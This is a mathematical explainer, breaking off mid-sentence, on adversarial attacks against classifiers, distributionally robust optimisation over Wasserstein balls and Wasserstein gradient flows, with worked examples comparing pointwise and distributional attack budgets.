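# Distributional adversarial attacks and Wasserstein gradient flows

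## What is an adversarial attack, and how can the attacker be a probability distribution?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. In the standard case, image classification, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that had classified the object correctly now assigns it the wrong label, often with high confidence. These attacks matter for security and for understanding how much a model's output depends on details that should be irrelevant.

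Most attacks change one input at a time. A distributional adversarial attack instead treats all the data as a probability distribution and moves that distribution towards inputs on which the model does badly, within a limit on how far the mass may travel. The mathematics comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least movement of mass. The Wasserstein distance measures how much movement that takes. A Wasserstein gradient flow is a path of distributions along which some quantity decreases as steeply as possible relative to the Wasserstein distance travelled. Such a flow can describe data changing continuously into adversarial data, and the best-known attack algorithms are step-by-step approximations of one.

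### Attacks on a single input

Take a classifier $h$, an input $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and the correct label $y$. A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ scores how badly the output fits the label. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that $h$ assigns to $y$: near zero when the classifier is confidently right, and very large when it is confidently wrong. The attacker looks for a nearby input with the highest possible loss:

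$$\max_{x' :\, \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(h(x'), y).$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The norm is usually the max norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, which measures the largest change in any one coordinate, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel shift by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can maximise $-\ell(h(x'), y_{\text{target}})$ instead. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) points out that this leaves the structure of the problem unchanged.

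For a neural network this maximum has no formula. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, got round the difficulty by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at $x$. A small perturbation $\eta$ then raises the loss by about $\nabla_x \ell \cdot \eta$. Because the max norm limits each coordinate separately, the best choice is to push every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its partial derivative:

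$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(h(x), y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but takes it with respect to the input and keeps the weights fixed.

As an example of FGSM, take a logistic regression model with labels $+1$ and $-1$. It gives the label $+1$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $w = (2, -3, 1)$. The input $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$ has the label $+1$. Its score $w \cdot x$ is 0.7, so the correct label gets probability 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is about $(-0.66, 1.00, -0.33)$, with signs $(-1, +1, -1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, FGSM moves the input to $(0.3, 0.4, 0.1)$. The score falls to $-0.5$ and the probability of the correct label falls to 0.38, so the loss rises to 0.97 and the prediction changes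 to $-1$.

The score fell by 1.2, which is $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. No other point within the budget lowers it further, so for a linear model FGSM solves the attack problem exactly. The same product accounts for the damage that invisible changes can do. If the input has $n$ coordinates and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shift is 0.78, enough to overturn a score of 0.7. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the error rate was 99%. (With an intercept $b$, the worst-case loss of such a model is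 $\log(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)))$. The version in their paper has the sign of the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term wrong when $y = -1$.)

A deep network is not linear, and the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at the far end of a step. The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, which is what Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did:

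$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^k + \tau\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(h(x^k), y)\big)\Big), \qquad x^0 = x.$$

Here $\tau$ is the step size, and clipping moves any coordinate more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. This method is called iterated FGSM, or IFGSM. On the linear model above, four steps of 0.05 end in the same corner as one step of 0.2. On a curved loss, the signs can change between steps, so the two methods can end at different points. Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterated version damaged an ImageNet classifier's accuracy more than the single step when $\varepsilon$ was below 48 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

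Projected gradient descent (PGD) is any method that alternates gradient steps with projection back onto the permitted set. In the attack literature, it usually means the sign-gradient form just given, often started from a random point inside the permitted box. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test.

Neither method certifies that it has found the maximum. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation. Mądry and colleagues studied the problem experimentally, restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but their loss values were close together, with no extreme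 outliers. This is good evidence that a gradient-based attacker gains little from further restarts. There could still be an isolated higher peak that gradients fail to reach, so a model's accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. If $h_\theta$ is a model with parameters $\theta$ and the data follow a distribution $\mu$, the aim is

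$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(h_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch and updates $\theta$ on the perturbed inputs, keeping the original labels. This assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the correct label to be the same at $x'$ as at $x$.

### From a perturbed point to a perturbed distribution

Adversarial training takes an expectation over a data distribution, but PGD generates each adversarial sample independently. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, objected to this mismatch because an attacker wants to raise the expected loss, which depends on the whole distribution. They proposed searching directly for an adversarial data distribution, which required a way to describe such a distribution and measure how far it lies from the original.

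An ordinary attack already produces one. FGSM with a fixed budget is a map $T$ that sends each labelled input to its perturbed version. If the inputs follow $\mu$, the perturbed inputs follow the pushforward of $\mu$ under $T$:

$$(T_\#\mu)(A) = \mu\big(T^{-1}(A)\big).$$

The mass in a region $A$ after the attack is the mass of all the points that $T$ sends into $A$. For a dataset of $N$ samples, the original distribution $\mu$ is $\frac1N\sum_i \delta_{z_i}$ and the pushforward $T_\#\mu$ is $\frac1N\sum_i \delta_{T(z_i)}$, where $\delta_z$ is a unit of mass at the point $z$. The expected loss under $T_\#\mu$ is then the average loss of the perturbed samples.

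A map must send all the mass at a point to the same destination, but an attacker who randomises may want to split it. A coupling can describe both kinds of attack. It is a joint distribution $\pi$ of original and perturbed inputs whose first marginal is $\mu$ and second marginal is the attacked distribution $\nu$, so $\pi(A \times B)$ is the amount of mass that moves from $A$ to $B$. Two distributions generally have many couplings, and some move mass much farther on average than others.

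Suppose that half the mass starts at 0 on a line and half at 4, and that after the attack half is at 1 and half at 7. The mass could have travelled in several ways:

| Coupling | Mean distance | Root-mean-square distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 and 4 → 7 | 2 | 2.24 | 3 |
| each starting point splits evenly between 1 and 7 | 3.5 | 4.12 | 7 |
| 0 → 7 and 4 → 1 | 5 | 5.39 | 7 |

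A Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling. For a finite exponent $p \ge 1$, with $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ the set of all couplings,

$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)} \Big(\int \|x-x'\|^p \, d\pi(x,x')\Big)^{1/p},$$

and in the limiting case

$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\pi\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)}\; \pi\text{-}\operatorname{ess\,sup}\, \|x-x'\|.$$

The essential supremum is the largest distance that any mass travels, ignoring sets of pairs with zero mass. In the example, the coupling in the top row is optimal for all three distances, so $W_1 = 2$, $W_2 = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ and $W_\infty = 3$. In general, $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows, and it approaches $W_\infty$.

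The gap between a large finite $p$ and $p = \infty$ is wider than that limit may suggest. Weigand and colleagues illustrate it with the sequence

$$\mu_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\delta_0 + \frac1n\,\delta_1,$$

which has nearly all its mass at 0 and a shrinking remainder at 1. To turn $\mu_n$ into $\delta_0$ there is only one possible coupling, since everything must end at 0. A share $1/n$ of the mass moves a distance of 1 and the rest stays put, so

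$$W_p(\mu_n,\delta_0) = \Big(\frac1n \cdot 1^p\Big)^{1/p} = n^{-1/p}, \qquad W_\infty(\mu_n,\delta_0) = 1.$$

At $n = 100$, the $W_1$ distance is 0.01 and the $W_2$ distance is 0.1. As $n$ grows, the $W_p$ distance tends to zero for every finite $p$, but the $W_\infty$ distance stays at 1 because it is the largest distance that any mass moves, however little mass moves that far.

With a dataset of 10,000 inputs and a $W_2$ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, 100 inputs by 1, or a single input by 10. With a $W_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move any input, but none by more than 0.1. Pointwise attacks have the same limit, and a $W_\infty$ adversary is equivalent to separate attacks on each input.

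### Labels and the robust training problem

So far only inputs have moved. A labelled dataset is a distribution over pairs $(x,y)$, and an attacker free to move mass among pairs could raise the loss trivially by relabelling a dog as a cat. The usual remedy is to make that move infinitely expensive. In the definitions above, the cost

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ +\infty & \text{if } y\neq y'\end{cases}$$

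takes the place of $\|x - x'\|$. Any coupling that carries a positive amount of mass from one label to another then has infinite cost. Distributions at a finite distance from $\mu$ therefore have exactly the same proportions of labels: if 60% of the original images are dogs, so are 60% of the attacked ones. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe the rule as a ban on attacking the class distribution. The same device can protect other things. Sinha and colleagues note that an infinite cost for changes outside a small patch of an image gives an attacker who can tamper with that patch alone.

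With this cost in place, the training problem against a distributional adversary is

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{\nu:\, W_p(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\nu}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) over a Wasserstein ball. In practice, the training set replaces the unknown $\mu$. The attacker takes the supremum and the defender takes the minimum. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses around each sample, and DRO minimises the worst average loss over the distributions in the ball. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) presents the three objectives side by side and describes pointwise adversarial training as protecting a model against local perturbations of the data but leaving it exposed to global shifts in the distribution.

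The problem involves two choices of exponent. The $p$ in $W_p$ governs how unevenly the attacker can distribute the budget across images, while the norm inside the cost governs how unevenly the attacker can distribute a perturbation across the pixels of one image. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call these image-wise and pixel-wise flexibility in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) combines the max norm on pixels with $p = 2$ across images, so an attack there can resemble FGSM within an image and still perturb some images much more than others.

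A search over all distributions in a ball sounds hopeless, but a duality result reduces it to something close to the attack problem at the start. For $p = 2$, and for losses and costs that meet mild conditions,

$$\sup_{\nu:\,W_2(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_\nu[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^2 + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(h_\theta(x'),y) - \lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

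The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of squared distance. For a given $\lambda$, the attacker solves a separate problem for each input, moving it to the point that maximizes the loss minus the penalty. The inputs affect one another only through $\lambda$, which is the same for all of them and is determined by the total budget.

Many methods fix $\lambda$ instead of searching for the right value, which turns the hard limit into a penalty. Sinha and colleagues showed that for a smooth loss and a high enough $\lambda$, the inner problem is strongly concave, so gradient ascent finds its unique maximum. However, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues observe that neural networks need such a large $\lambda$ for this that the attacker barely changes the inputs, and the robust objective moves back towards the ordinary one. For an attacker strong enough to be of interest, the inner problem is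 again non-concave, and any practical method solves it only approximately.

A penalty can also impose a hard limit on how far each input moves. Kim and Kwon subtract the transport cost from the expected loss, and set that cost to 0 for moves of at most $\varepsilon$ and to infinity for longer moves. The attacker can therefore move each input by up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty, but no farther.

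### Another meaning of "Wasserstein attack"

Part of the literature uses the same terms for a different idea, in which a single image is the distribution. A greyscale image's pixel values, divided by their sum, form a probability distribution over pixel positions. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, define the permitted perturbations of an image as a $W_1$ ball around it. The distance measures how far brightness has to move across the picture, so shifting an image by one pixel is a small change even if every pixel value changes greatly. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) introduced the attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They cut the accuracy of a standard image classifier from 94.7% to 3% with perturbations limited to the equivalent of moving a tenth of the image's mass by one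 pixel. Their attack perturbs each example separately, and they contrast it with the approach of Sinha and colleagues, which moves probability mass in the data distribution instead of brightness within an image.

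## When can a distributional adversary do more damage than separate attacks on each input?

A distributional adversary can usually do more damage than separate attacks when its budget $\varepsilon$ is measured in $W_p$ with finite $p$, because it can move easily attacked inputs by less than $\varepsilon$ and harder ones by more. It can never do less, because $W_p$ is at most $W_\infty$, so every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the data in $W_\infty$ is also within $\varepsilon$ in $W_p$. Under a $W_\infty$ budget, the adversary does exactly as much damage as the best pointwise attack.

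### Why a $W_\infty$ budget gives no advantage

Weigand and colleagues prove the equivalence for a continuously differentiable loss. With an infinite cost for changing a label,

$$\max_{\nu:\,W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\nu}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(h(x'),y)\Big].$$

The left side is the damage done by the worst distribution, and the right side is the average damage when an attacker finds the worst point around each input. The proof shows that the two sides are equal.

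Start with any distribution $\nu$ in the ball. Some coupling $\pi$ attains the $W_\infty$ distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$, so under $\pi$ almost all the mass moves by at most $\varepsilon$ and keeps its label. Now follow the mass that starts at one labelled input $(x,y)$. The coupling spreads it over one or more destinations, according to a conditional distribution $\psi_{x,y}$, and all of these destinations lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Hence

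$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\int \ell(h(x'),y)\,d\psi_{x,y}(x')\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(h(x'),y)\Big].$$

The inequality holds because the integral is an average of losses within the permitted region, and an average cannot exceed the largest value. For the same reason, splitting an input's mass cannot help the attacker. If half the mass goes to a point with loss 3 and half to a point with loss 2, the input contributes 2.5. Sending all of it to the first point gives 3, with no penalty for the longer move as long as it stays within $\varepsilon$.

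For the other direction, let $r_\varepsilon(x,y)$ be a point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ where the loss is highest. Such a point exists because the loss is continuous and the closed ball is compact. Let $\nu^*$ be the pushforward that moves each input $x$ to $r_\varepsilon(x,y)$ and keeps its label. Pairing each input with its new position gives a coupling that moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$, so $\nu^*$ lies in the $W_\infty$ ball. Its expected loss equals the right side of the equation. An ordinary deterministic attack therefore produces the worst distribution.

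This construction also requires the map from inputs to worst points to be measurable, because otherwise it has no pushforward. A map is measurable if the set of inputs it sends into any (Borel) region has a well-defined mass. When worst points tie, some ways of choosing among them can violate this condition. Suppose the data lie along a vertical line in the plane and the loss is the squared distance from that line. Every input then has equally bad points to its left and right. If a sufficiently pathological rule determines which inputs go left, the mass that ends up there has no defined value. Weigand and colleagues use the measurable maximum theorem, which guarantees at least one measurable choice of worst points under the conditions here. For a finite dataset, any choice works.

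The inequality relied on a coupling that attains the $W_\infty$ distance, and in exotic spaces such a coupling may not exist. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives an example in which the data are spread evenly along the left edge of a square and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. An artificial metric places each input at distance 102 from the point directly opposite, and at distance 101 plus the difference in height from every other point on the right edge. With a budget of 101, no single input can reach the right edge, so the pointwise attacker achieves a loss of 0. But pairing each input with a point slightly above or below it brings the largest distance as close to 101 as desired. The $W_\infty$ distance between the even distributions on the two edges is the infimum of these largest distances,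 so it equals 101. The distributional adversary can therefore choose the even distribution on the right edge, which gives a loss of 1.

The error rate is discontinuous because it jumps at the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pointwise formula, with a supremum in place of the maximum, holds for every continuous cost on a complete separable metric space, without requiring the loss to be continuous. Their theorem therefore covers the error rate when applied to each class separately.

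### What a finite exponent changes

Suppose an attack moves the $i$-th of $N$ inputs by a distance $d_i$. A $W_\infty$ budget imposes $N$ separate limits, $d_i \le \varepsilon$. An attack meets a $W_p$ budget if

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i^{\,p} \le \varepsilon^p.$$

This single constraint ties the inputs together, since whatever the attacker saves on one input is available for another. The duality formula given earlier for $p=2$ separates them again by putting a price on movement. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version, for every finite $p\ge1$ and every $\varepsilon>0$:

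$$\sup_{\nu:\,W_p(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_\nu[\ell] = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(h(x'),y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Their assumptions are weak. The loss must be measurable, and its expectation under $\mu$ must not be $-\infty$. The transport cost must be measurable, non-negative and zero for mass that stays put. It may be infinite, as it is for a change of label. They also assume an "interchangeability principle", under which choosing the best destination for each input and then averaging gives the same value as optimising over all joint distributions whose first marginal is $\mu$. This principle holds for any finite dataset and for any Borel distribution on a complete separable metric space, such as $\mathbb{R}^d$ paired with a finite set of labels. Some earlier proofs needed a piecewise concave loss,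 a condition neural networks do not generally meet.

The proof relies on the attacker being able to randomise. Let $L(\rho)$ be the worst expected loss when the average of $\|x'-x\|^p$ is at most $\rho$. If an attacker flips a fair coin to choose between two attacks, the average of $\|x'-x\|^p$ and the expected loss are each halfway between their values for the two attacks. So $L$ is concave, meaning its value halfway between two values of $\rho$ is at least the average of its values at those two points.

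An increasing concave curve lies on or below its tangent lines and, at every $\rho>0$, touches at least one of them. (If $L$ is infinite, both sides of the duality formula are infinite.) The line of slope $\lambda$ that touches the curve has intercept $\sup_\rho\{L(\rho)-\lambda\rho\}$. This is the largest value an attacker can achieve for the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. $L(\rho)$ is the smallest value of $\lambda\rho$ plus the intercept, over all $\lambda\ge0$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the attacker chooses a destination for each input separately, which gives the expectation in the formula.

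The optimal $\lambda$ is therefore the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the budget $\varepsilon^p$. An attacker moves an input only if the loss rises by at least $\lambda$ times the $p$-th power of the distance moved, so an input in a flat region of the loss stays where it is.

The coin-flip argument fails for $W_\infty$. A coin flip between an attack that moves mass by at most 0.1 and one that moves some of it by 0.5 still moves some mass by 0.5, so randomising doesn't reduce the budget needed. The worst-case loss under $W_\infty$ need not be concave in the budget, and it can jump.

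How much the adversary gains from pooling depends on the loss. Bai and colleagues describe the finite-$p$ threat as strictly stronger than the pointwise one. The set of permitted attacks is certainly larger, but the damage need not be. For a linear loss $w\cdot x$ and any coupling within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\cdot(x'-x)] \le \|w\|_*\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\|w\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm (the sum of absolute weights when the max norm measures perturbations). Shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction already achieves this, so all exponents give the same answer. At the other extreme is a loss that grows exponentially with distance. An attacker can move a share $m$ of the mass by $\varepsilon m^{-1/p}$ without exceeding the budget, and as $m$ shrinks the loss at the destination grows faster than the share falls. Zhang and colleagues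 find the worst case to be infinite for such a loss under every finite $p$, but finite under $W_\infty$ in their portfolio example. Image classifiers lie between these extremes, because pixel values have a limited range and the error rate cannot exceed 100%.

### Two inputs and one budget

Suppose two correctly classified inputs have equal weight. The near input is 0.1 from the decision boundary, and the far input is 0.5 from it. The budget is 0.2, the error rate measures the damage, and a point on the boundary counts as an error.

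Under $W_\infty$, the near input can cross and the far one cannot, so the worst error rate is 50%.

Under $W_p$, moving mass part of the way to the boundary spends budget and gains nothing, and moving it beyond the nearest boundary point is equally wasteful. The attacker therefore only has to decide how much mass to send from each input to the boundary. Call these amounts $v_1$ and $v_2$. The problem is

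$$\max\; v_1+v_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.1^p\,v_1+0.5^p\,v_2\le0.2^p,\qquad 0\le v_1,v_2\le\tfrac12.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which a packer with a weight limit may take part of an item. Every unit of mass has the same value, so the adversary does best by moving the mass with the lowest transport cost first. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) derive this form for any finite dataset in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, by applying linear-programming duality to the dual formula for the error rate. Their budget limits the expected transport cost, so for $W_p$ the cost of an input is its distance to the boundary raised to the power $p$.

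For $W_1$, moving all of the near input's mass across the boundary uses $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ of the budget. The remaining 0.15 is enough to move $0.15/0.5=0.30$ of mass from the far input, so the error rate is $0.50+0.30=80\%$.

For $W_2$, the budget is $0.2^2=0.04$, and moving the near input uses $0.5\times0.01=0.005$ of it. The remaining 0.035 is enough to move $0.035/0.25=0.14$ of mass from the far input, so the error rate is 64%. Squaring the distances makes long moves use relatively more of the budget, so the adversary can move less mass from the far input than under $W_1$.

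The same calculation at other budgets gives the following worst error rates:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The $W_\infty$ column jumps at 0.1 and 0.5, the distances of the two inputs, and is constant in between. The other columns rise continuously with the budget until they reach 100%. When $p$ is finite, even a budget too small for any pointwise attack to succeed produces errors.

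The dual formula confirms the result and gives the price. Under $W_2$ with a budget of 0.2, the optimal $\lambda$ is $1/0.5^2=4$. Crossing the boundary gains 1, so the near input has a net gain of $1-4\times0.01=0.96$ and the far input a net gain of $1-4\times0.25=0$. The dual value is

$$4\times0.04+\tfrac12(0.96)+\tfrac12(0)=0.64.$$

At this transport penalty, the attacker is indifferent between moving the far input and leaving it alone. At any higher penalty the far input would stay and part of the budget would go unused, while at any lower penalty all of its mass would cross, for a total transport cost of 0.13, more than three times the budget. The attacker therefore sends 28% of the far input's mass across, which in practice means attacking that input with probability 0.28.

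Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show that when the loss does not grow too fast, a worst-case distribution can be a mixture of two pushforwards. The two maps choose different solutions where the penalised problem has ties. In the example, both maps send the near input to the boundary, but only one also moves the far input. The map that moves only the near input has a transport cost of 0.005 and gets 72% of the weight. The other has a transport cost of 0.13 and gets 28%, which makes the average cost exactly 0.04.

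In this example, the adversary's whole advantage comes from splitting inputs between destinations. If it had to send each input to a single destination, it could move only the near one, and the error rate would be 50% under $W_1$ and $W_2$ too. The adversary needs to split inputs only because there are just two of them. With 50 inputs at each distance, a deterministic attack under $W_2$ can move all 50 near inputs and 14 far ones, which again gives an error rate of 64%. Under $W_1$, it can move all the near inputs and 30 far ones, which gives 80%.

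Splitting an input's mass among several destinations never matters much in a large dataset. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, treat the case in which the attacker chooses destinations from a finite list. The best allocation of mass is then a linear program with one mass constraint for each of the $N$ inputs and one shared budget constraint. It has an optimal solution with at most $N+1$ destinations, so the attacker needs to split at most one input. With equal weights, that input contributes at most $1/N$ to the error rate. On a test set of 10,000 images, nearly all the advantage over separate attacks must therefore come from dividing the budget unevenly among the images.

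The two budgets measure different properties of a classifier. Under $W_\infty$, the worst error rate is the share of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, where inputs that are already misclassified count as distance zero. Under $W_1$, the attacker solves the knapsack by moving the nearest inputs first until the budget runs out. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst error rate is then at most $\rho$ exactly when $\rho$ times the average distance of the nearest fraction $\rho$ of inputs is at least $\varepsilon$. In the example, the nearest 80% of inputs have an average distance of 0.25, and $0.8\times0.25=0.2$. For a neural network, the hard part is finding these distances, for which attacks give only upper bounds.

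### Which budget describes a real threat?

The argument for a per-input limit starts with the attacker's need to avoid detection. Weigand and colleagues introduce the budget as a practical stand-in for the requirement that the change be "imperceptible". If a person or a filter examines every image, small changes to some images do not hide a large change to another. If 0.2 is the largest change that escapes notice in the two-input example, the attacks that produce the 64% and 80% figures are not feasible, because both move some mass by 0.5.

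A large enough change can also alter what an image shows. The attacked distribution keeps the original label, so if a cat is changed into a convincing dog, a classifier that labels it a dog is wrongly counted as making an error. At most a share $(\varepsilon/r)^p$ of the mass can move farther than $r$, because otherwise those moves alone would exceed the budget, so a larger exponent $p$ allows fewer large changes. For 10,000 test images and a budget of 8/255 in the max norm, with a complete replacement of an image counted as a change of 1, a $W_2$ attacker can replace at most 9 images and a $W_1$ attacker at most 313. The objection is serious for $W_1$ and weaker for $W_2$, although changes much smaller than a complete replacement can also mislead a person.

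Pooling also assumes that the attacker knows both the network and the data distribution, and Bai and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both. The attacker needs this knowledge to find the common multiplier $\lambda$, because how much of the budget to use on one input depends on all the others. If the near input in the example were 0.2 from the boundary instead of 0.1, the mass that a $W_2$ attacker could move from the far input would fall from 0.14 to 0.08. A pointwise limit better describes someone trying to get a single doctored photograph past a filter, who doesn't have to divide a budget among inputs.

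A limit on the average perturbation makes more sense when all the inputs draw on the same fixed amount of computing time or money, because the attacker has no reason to divide it equally. Bai and colleagues point out that such an attacker can perturb images near the decision boundary only slightly and put more of the budget into those farther away. They also found that networks trained to resist pointwise attacks lost significantly more accuracy to these attacks than to pointwise ones.

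The argument is stronger when there is no attacker. Bai and colleagues connect distributional robustness to Knightian uncertainty, the economist's term for not knowing the right probabilities, as opposed to facing known ones. Here the uncertainty is about how well the dataset describes the world. If a hospital replaces its scanner, some images may change a great deal and others hardly at all. No one is trying to hide these changes, so a strict limit on the change to each image would be arbitrary.

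Even without distribution shift, a training set differs from the population. If a Wasserstein ball around the training data contains the true distribution, the worst loss in the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss. $W_\infty$ works poorly for this bound. Suppose half the population is at 0 and half at 1, and a sample of 100 has 49 points at 0 and 51 at 1. Matching the population requires moving 1% of the sample's mass a distance of 1, which is enough to make the $W_\infty$ error 1. A $W_\infty$ ball large enough to contain the true distribution would therefore let the adversary move every input across the whole space.

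For finite $p$, general guarantees exist, but they are very weak for images. Bai and colleagues use a bound on the expected $W_p$ distance between a sample of size $N$ and the population that shrinks like $N^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of input coordinates. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates each, so going from one image to all 50,000 lowers the bound by about 0.35%. Bai and colleagues cite other work that avoids the dependence on dimension under additional assumptions, so the out-of-sample argument still has some support, but it does not justify the particular budgets used for image classifiers.

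The average budget has another advantage for training. A pointwise objective based on the error rate can't distinguish between classifiers that have every input farther than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary and make the same number of errors on the original data. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that a sufficiently small $W_1$ budget adds $\varepsilon/\eta$ to the error rate, where $\eta$ is the smallest distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary. Take ten equally weighted inputs, all correctly classified, and a budget of 0.01. The worst error rate is 9.1% if $\eta=0.11$ and 3.3% if $\eta=0.3$, whereas a pointwise attack with the same budget causes no errors in either case. Among the classifiers with the fewest errors on the original data, the $W_1$ objective is lowest for the one with the largest margin.

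Both kinds of limit can be imposed at once, because the duality theorem allows infinite costs. A modeller can set the cost to $\|x'-x\|^p$ for moves up to some distance $r$ and to infinity for longer moves. The supremum in the dual formula then runs only over points within $r$ of the original input. In the two-input example, a cap of 0.4 prevents the adversary from moving the far input enough to cause an error, so the error rate stays at 50% however large the average budget is.

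## How does a Wasserstein gradient flow turn data into an adversarial distribution?

A Wasserstein gradient flow moves each input in the direction in which its loss rises fastest, at a speed equal to the length of the loss gradient. All the inputs start together and stop together, when the distribution they form reaches the edge of the budget. For a small budget and a smooth loss, the result is nearly the worst distribution within the budget, though it is exactly the worst only for special losses.

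The flow below uses the $W_2$ distance with the Euclidean norm because the velocity is then exactly the gradient. Until we reintroduce labels, $\ell(x)$ is the loss at $x$ for a fixed classifier and label.

### Steepest descent on the negative loss

For a single point, the gradient flow of a function $F$ is the path that solves $dx/dt = -\nabla F(x)$. An attacker wants to raise the loss $\ell$, so $F=-\ell$ and the path solves $dx/dt=\nabla\ell(x)$, which is gradient ascent on the loss.

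For a distribution $\mu$, the corresponding energy is the negative expected loss,

$$\mathcal{E}(\mu) = -\int \ell(x)\,d\mu(x).$$

This is a potential energy, the average of one fixed function of the input. To descend on it, one needs a substitute for the gradient, and the construction starts from the first variation. This is the function $\frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta\mu}$ for which

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{E}(\mu+s\chi)\Big|_{s=0}=\int \frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta\mu}\,d\chi$$

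whenever $\chi$ rearranges mass without changing the total. Its value at $x$ is the change in energy per unit of mass added at $x$. Adding a constant to it makes no difference, since any mass added in one place has to come from another. For a potential energy $\int V\,d\mu$, the perturbation adds $s\int V\,d\chi$, so the first variation is simply $V$. For the attacker's energy it is $-\ell$.

The first variation prices the removal of mass from one place and its reappearance in another. Transport has to carry the mass through the space in between. If the mass at $x$ moves with velocity $v(x)$, the energy changes at the rate

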